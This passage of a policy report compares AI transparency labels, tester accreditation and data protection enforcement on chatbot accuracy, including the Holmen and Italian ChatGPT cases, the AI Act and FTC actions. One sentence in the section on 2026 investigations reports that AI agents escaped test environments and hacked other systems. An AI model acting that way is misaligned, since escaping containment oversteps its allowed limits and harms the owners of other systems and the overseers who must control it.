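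The card is voluntary, and each company writes its own. IMDA asks for at least one specific statement on each subject and rejects "we take safety seriously" as too vague, but it doesn't require companies to publish scores. Its example of an acceptable statement about reliability is that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should verify its answers before important decisions. That is true of every chatbot, so it doesn't help users choose between them. On data, the guidelines suggest details that differ between products, such as how long a company keeps conversations and whether it trains on them. A company could therefore follow the guidelines and still tell users much more about privacy than about accuracy.

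Singapore is also working on the tests themselves. MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025) describes a guide for developers that covers made-up answers, undesirable content and data leaks, among other risks. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 IMDA announced a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI.

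That scheme assesses the testers and gives no mark to the products they test. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* recognises a testing company for 12 months, for a documented range of risks. The foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested AI system is safe and that a test does not cover later updates. Advertisers could easily leave out these warnings. The claim "Tested by an accredited firm" would be true even if the firm had tested only for data leaks, or had found serious problems.

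The UK government considered certifying AI assessors, certifying their methods and accrediting their companies, and it also chose to begin with the assessors. It has not yet certified methods, partly because good practice is still developing and certification is static. It left certification of AI products out of the programme. BCS, the professional body for computing, describes the next step in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS leads a group, convened in June 2026 for an initial year, that is writing a code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, and working out what information they need from companies.

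British companies can also get a certificate for how they manage AI. In November 2025, the UK's national accreditation service first accredited a body to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025). Like the standards for information security and privacy, this standard covers how an organisation is run.

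| Scheme | What it covers | Privacy | Accuracy | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's info card | A chatbot, as its provider describes it | Statement | Statement, score optional | Statement about safety |
| Singapore's developer guide | Methods for testing an application | Data leaks | Made-up answers | Undesirable content |
| Singapore's tester accreditation | A testing company | Depends on the agreed scope | Depends on the agreed scope | Depends on the agreed scope |
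| UK assurance programme | Assessors' skills and ethics | No product result | No product result | No product result |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management of AI | No product result | No product result | No product result |

None of these schemes gives a shopper an independently tested error rate for the assistant on her phone. Training assessors before issuing labels may make sense, because a label from an incompetent assessor could do more harm than no label. But until product labels exist, users will mostly see whatever companies choose to tell them.

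### Rewriting a privacy promise

The tax assistant's maker might currently write, "Your data is private and secure." This leaves out who can see the data, whether it is secure against hackers, staff or advertisers, and how anyone checked these claims. It also leaves out how well the assistant works. The illustrative notice below uses invented figures, and nobody has tested its effect on users.

| | What we tested | Result | What we did not test |
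|---|---|---|---|
| Your data | In September 2026 an outside auditor searched our servers for conversations more than 30 days old. | The auditor found none. | Whether a hacker could break in |
| Wrong answers | We asked the assistant 900 questions about salaries and 100 about self-employment. | Salaries: 891 right, 9 wrong. Self-employment: 69 right, 31 wrong. | Foreign income, inheritance, and questions in languages other than English |
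| Acting without permission | We asked for a draft tax form 300 times. | It never filed the form. | Tasks that take more than one session |

*These results are for version 4.2. We will repeat the tests when we change the model. Check every figure before you file it, and ask an accountant about self-employment.*

The notice no longer includes the word "secure" because nobody tested the system by trying to break into it. It reports right and wrong answers together, and it separates the two kinds of question because an average across them would mislead almost everyone who is self-employed. The result in the first row is not evidence for the result in the second, so a user who cares about accuracy has to look at the accuracy result.

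Some of the results are weaker than they look. An assistant that files a form without permission in 1 of every 100 tasks, on average, would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 tasks without doing so, by the same arithmetic as for dangerous answers. The maker also ran the second and third tests itself.

The original promise was six words long, and many people won't read a table. IMDA recommends putting a summary first, with details for those who want them. The first screen could show, "This AI answered 40 of 1,000 test questions wrong, mostly about self-employment. We delete conversations after 30 days."

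The new notice might also backfire. Users might trust the assistant more just because the notice looks thorough, as may have happened with de Almeida and colleagues' longer label. Or they might trust it less and switch to a worse product that advertises only its privacy.

Researchers could test this by showing one group the old promise and another the new notice. Each group would estimate how often the assistant is right about salaries and about self-employment, then use it to fill in a practice tax return. The researchers would plant some wrong answers among the assistant's responses. If the notice works, the people who see it will expect more errors about self-employment than about salaries, and will copy fewer of the wrong answers onto the form than the other group.

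## How far does data protection law govern what an AI system does?

EU law regulates what the maker of an AI tax assistant does with personal data, but doesn't generally require the company to publish the assistant's error rate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, also covers some of the assistant's behaviour, because an answer about a person can be personal data. The GDPR covers false statements about people and some decisions software makes about them, but not most other mistakes.

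### Accuracy, automated decisions and design

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Whether data counts as accurate depends on why the company holds it. In Nowak, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers are his personal data. But he can't have wrong answers corrected afterwards, because an exam script is meant to record what he knew on the day.

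Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if, for example, it needs to for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for a human to step in and contest the result. A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

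Someone turned down for a loan can use Article 22 of the GDPR to challenge the decision, but the article sets no maximum error rate. Under the regulation's preamble, companies that profile people should minimise the risk of errors, but the preamble isn't binding.

Article 25 requires companies to build the principles of data protection into their products. Accuracy is one of those principles, so a company arguably has to design its chatbot to avoid false statements about people.

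### A false murder story and a wrong drug dose

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, 2025).

Suppose the same chatbot tells another user that adults can safely take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual maximum. That answer could kill her, but Article 5 doesn't apply because the answer is about a drug, not a person. Holmen has a right under the GDPR to have the false story corrected or erased, but the second user has no right under it to a correct answer, even though she is in more physical danger.

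Article 5 might apply if she had typed in her weight and her liver condition and asked how much she could take, because the answer would then be about her. She could still have trouble getting the answer corrected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the right to correction applies to facts that someone can prove true or false, and usually not to opinions. A doctor's mistaken diagnosis can stay in a patient's file because it accurately records what the doctor thought at the time. A company could try the same argument about a chatbot's medical advice.

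A tax bill is more clearly a matter of fact. If the assistant tells a user that she owes €3,000 when she owes €4,200, it has arguably produced inaccurate personal data about her. But she has to notice the mistake before she can ask for a correction, and her right to correction covers only her own figure, so the next user could get a wrong figure for the same reason.

A false statement about a real person may fall outside the GDPR if it is obviously invented. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen explains that the test is whether the output appears fictional or factual. A crime story that a user asked for would probably appear fictional. The output about Holmen appeared factual because it combined the invented crime with his full name and details that resembled his real life.

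The user with the wrong dose would have to rely on other laws. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. They don't treat information alone as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's advice is covered. The Digital Services Act may also help, because it requires the largest online services to assess and reduce risks, including risks to public health. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that ChatGPT faces additional obligations under the Act.

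### Italy's action against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying users, including 440 in Italy. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there.

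The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and didn't check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false answers, which made the personal data in them inaccurate.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists the nine conditions the authority set in April for lifting the ban. The one about accuracy required OpenAI to give people a way to have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted. The other eight were about privacy notices, the legal basis for training, the right to object, age checks and a publicity campaign. None of the nine required OpenAI to measure how often ChatGPT was wrong.

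OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to make corrections, and that people could send requests by email or through a form. In November 2023 it told the authority that it corrected errors where possible, for example through further training. Where that wasn't enough, it stopped the model from giving out the person's information. This may protect someone like Holmen, but it doesn't make answers about drugs or tax more accurate.

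The authority decided the case in November 2024 and announced a €15 million fine that December. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called it "disproportionate" and promised to appeal. The decision breaks down the fine as follows:

| Alleged infringement | Fine |
|---|---|
| No established legal basis for training, poor privacy notices and no age checks | €9,000,000 |
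| Failure to run the publicity campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the data breach to the Italian authority | €320,000 |
| Inaccurate answers | None (sent to Ireland) |

None of the fine was for wrong answers, and more than a third of it was for an inadequate campaign to tell Italians about their data rights.

The authority did consider wrong answers. OpenAI argued that it had told users from the start not to treat ChatGPT as a source of accurate information, and that no large language model can be 100 percent accurate. It also cited a November 2023 study in which its models made things up less often than those of other leading services.

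In reply, the authority drew on a report from a task force of European privacy regulators. The task force accepted that OpenAI processes personal data to train a model, and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it thought users would probably take the answers as accurate anyway. A company should therefore warn users that its chatbot is unreliable, but the warning doesn't release the company from the duty of accuracy. This is stricter than Singapore's voluntary info card, on which a general warning about mistakes is enough.

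The Italian authority said the legal question was far from resolved and left it to the Irish regulator. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that base is. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority reasoned that the Irish regulator should handle this infringement because ChatGPT was still producing false statements on that date. It kept responsibility for the other infringements because it considered them to have ended by then.

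On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision. The judge found no legal basis for treating finished infringements differently from continuing ones. The Italian authority had not yet made a final decision when Ireland took over, so it should have handed over the whole case. The court decided the appeal on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

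*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, describes the Italian part of the case as closed for now. The firm expects the Irish regulator to take up the original allegations.

The case did lead OpenAI to report one error rate to the authority, but it was for age-checking software rather than ChatGPT. OpenAI proposed to check ages with Yoti, a company whose software can estimate a person's age from a selfie. It told the authority that the estimates were off by 1.79 years on average, and it listed Yoti's certificates, including those for information security and privacy management. A parent who wants to know whether the software might mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old can learn much more from the average error than from the certificates.

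### noyb's complaints about false statements

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to enforce the accuracy rule directly. Its first complaint against OpenAI, in April 2024, was that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) was himself. Schrems had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and OpenAI had replied that this was impossible. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but not correct the data.

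The complaint went to the Austrian regulator, which tried to arrange a settlement and then concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The Irish regulator passed it to its complaints unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records no later step and lists the case as still pending 19 months after noyb filed it.

Holmen's case followed in March 2025, when noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian regulator, arguing that the murder story broke the accuracy rule in Article 5. It wanted the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the story and adjust the model so that it stopped producing inaccurate results. By June 2025 this complaint too had moved to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

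ChatGPT no longer produces the false story about Holmen, even though no regulator has ruled on it. Heise online reports that noyb attributes the change to ChatGPT's ability to search the internet. The change helps Holmen, but a web search can improve a model's answer without removing the cause of the original error.

A dispute over training data can be easier to settle than one over a model's output, because a company can search its data for an email address but has no way to search a model's weights for every false thing the model might write about someone. In one complaint that the Data Protection Commission (2026) closed as amicably resolved, a company that trains AI models confirmed that it had not found the complainant's email address in its training data. It also promised to filter the complainant's data out of future training.

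The Irish Data Protection Commission's other work on AI is also mainly about data handling. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes what the Commission learned from supervising AI between 2021 and 2025. Its observations on AI technologies have sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. Of the GDPR complaints the Commission received in 2025, 42 percent were about access to data, 17 percent about erasure and 16 percent about fair processing.

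In its annual report, the regulator also warns that complaints it receives that were written with AI tools are often inaccurate or invalid, which can make it harder for people to exercise their rights.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU regulates the accuracy of some AI systems directly through the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants or select people for jobs.

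Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. It sets no minimum score, because an error rate that is acceptable for one use may be dangerous for another. But the developer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which are mainly for the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires developers of many high-risk systems to put these instructions in a public database, where a determined loan applicant could look up the figure.

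Article 10, on "data governance", is mostly about data quality rather than privacy. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These requirements can conflict with privacy. A developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, to find out whether a hiring system treats ethnic groups equally. The 2024 Act therefore allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

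The table compares the main European rules for three kinds of error.

| Rule | Chatbot's false murder story | Chatbot's wrong paracetamol limit | Wrong credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, accuracy (Article 5) | Applies if the story appears factual | Doesn't apply | Applies at least to the facts behind the score |
| GDPR, automated decisions (Article 22) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies if the lender draws strongly on the score |
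| AI Act, accuracy (Article 15) | Doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot | Doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot | Applies from December 2027 |

An ordinary consumer tax assistant is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses either, so Article 15 would not require its maker to state an error rate. Software designed to calculate drug doses, however, would normally count as a medical device and need to meet separate safety rules.

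Developers of general-purpose models, which chatbots and many other products run on, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Most must document how they trained and tested the model and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Regulators can request the test results. Developers don't have to publish them, but many do.

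### What the Digital Omnibus changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't require a bank's credit-scoring system to be accurate, although customers already have privacy rights against a wrong score.

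The part that would amend the GDPR was still a proposal in early December 2026, when campaigners protested against it. PPC Land (2026) says it aims to reduce legal uncertainty for developers who train models on publicly available data. As first proposed, it would confirm that a company can train AI on personal data without consent if the company has a legitimate interest that people's rights don't outweigh. Companies could also more easily justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made the same decision. Both changes would loosen limits on companies without requiring them to make fewer mistakes.

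### Privacy agencies in California and Brazil

California's privacy agency has some power over automated decisions. From January 2027, rules it completed in 2025 will require businesses to tell people before using software in place of human judgment for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. People will be able to ask how the software reached its decision, and often to refuse its use in decisions about them.

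Employers don't have to offer that right to refuse when they use software for certain hiring decisions, as long as the software works for their purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This gives them a reason to test it. But the rules apply to decisions about people, so they wouldn't cover a chatbot's general advice on paracetamol.

Brazil's Senate passed a broader bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would make the data protection authority, the ANPD, the coordinator of a national system for regulating AI. Regulators in fields such as health would keep their own responsibilities, so the ANPD would not have to judge drug doses, for example. The ANPD had already shown it could act quickly on data. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and it lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to inform users better.

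### American cases about accuracy

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission instead uses a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can apply to an AI system's wrong answer whether or not the answer is about a person.

In December 2023 the FTC settled a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and Rite Aid had failed to test its accuracy. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete images and the algorithms developed from them. A European privacy regulator could probably have brought a similar case, because a false match is inaccurate information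 about a person.

The FTC's case against Workado, settled in 2025, was about advertising. The company sold software that it claimed could tell with 98 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found the software only 53 percent accurate on general text. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

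The FTC could test Workado's claim because the company had published a number. If a company truthfully advertises only its privacy protections, the FTC has no accuracy claim to check. The company might still be acting unfairly if its product causes serious harm, as Rite Aid's did, but the FTC would have to show that harm. Enforcing the law only against false claims could encourage companies to say nothing about accuracy.

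### The 2026 investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, published by CBS News in October 2026, reports that the agency is investigating whether the two companies violated consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly requested documents on safety incidents and safeguards as well as privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can therefore examine a company's privacy promises and its products' behaviour in the same investigation.

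The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped, The Next Web reported in October.

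### Should privacy regulators lead on AI?

The best argument for relying on privacy regulators is that they already have staff, legal powers and experience with technology companies. Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. Privacy regulators can also impose large fines. Garante Privacy's *Facebook* announces a fine of €805 million against Meta.

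Data protection regulators can also change what companies do without fining them. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed posts. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that the regulator claims its supervision has significantly improved compliance and expects more cases involving AI agents. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) announced on 4 December 2026 that the regulator had been discussing agents and model training with several global technology companies.

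Privacy law also protects people who have never used a product. Holmen didn't need a contract with OpenAI to complain about the murder story. Patients wouldn't need one either if an AI agent took their records from a government database, which is easy to imagine after the Medicare portal breach.

Critics reply that privacy regulators rarely punish anyone. PPC Land cites official figures showing that 1.3 percent of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. According to noyb, Ireland had collected 0.6 percent of the fines it had imposed on large companies, and many of those companies were appealing.

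These figures suggest that users shouldn't assume a regulator has checked a product just because a strict law applies to it. They don't show that privacy law is ineffective. Many complaints are about a company that hasn't answered a request for data, and the best outcome may simply be that it answers. Companies may also change their behaviour to avoid a fine.

The record of GDPR enforcement against generative AI is thin. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The subtitle leaves out the €5 million fine that the Italian authority imposed in 2025 on the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot. In July 2026, after the article appeared, the authority also fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the infringements included poor privacy notices and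 a late assessment of privacy risks, and that the authority also found problems with age checks and the protection of minors. The Replika fine was likewise for the use of data, inadequate notices and missing age checks.

Even if privacy regulators enforced every rule they have, they would not deal with most wrong answers. More staff and faster decisions would help Holmen and Schrems, but not the user who got the wrong paracetamol limit. Privacy regulators are well placed to deal with false statements about people and unfair automated decisions. For other errors, governments need regulators who can judge the answers, such as medicines or financial advice regulators.

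People could also misjudge an AI system if they take compliance with privacy law as proof that it behaves well. The GDPR encourages certification seals for companies that handle data in line with its rules. Many of the Americans in Turow and colleagues' surveys misunderstood the words "privacy policy", so some people could easily overestimate what a seal guarantees. But Turow and colleagues did not ask whether people expect a company that complies with privacy law to have more accurate products.

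### Do privacy laws change public trust?

The GDPR doesn't seem to have made people trust organisations more with their data. In *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?*, Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same people in Germany more than once around the time the law took effect, and ran an experiment in which some participants read information about the GDPR. Neither the surveys nor the experiment provided evidence that the law had increased trust.

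One possible reason is that people hear about a privacy law mainly when a company breaks it. A law could then make data safer while making people more aware of the dangers, so trust might stay the same even though companies had become more trustworthy.

The German study was about data collectors in general, and there seems to be no comparable test of whether a privacy law changes trust in AI. The link the OECD found between confidence in regulation and optimism about government AI doesn't show that regulation caused the optimism, because some people may trust their government more overall.

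Italy's ban on ChatGPT could have provided a better test. Researchers could have surveyed people in Italy and a similar country before the ban and again after ChatGPT returned with new privacy notices. If trust in its data handling had risen more in Italy, the authority's action might have been the reason. If Italians had also come to think its answers were more accurate, that would have suggested spillover, because none of the nine conditions required ChatGPT to get more answers right.
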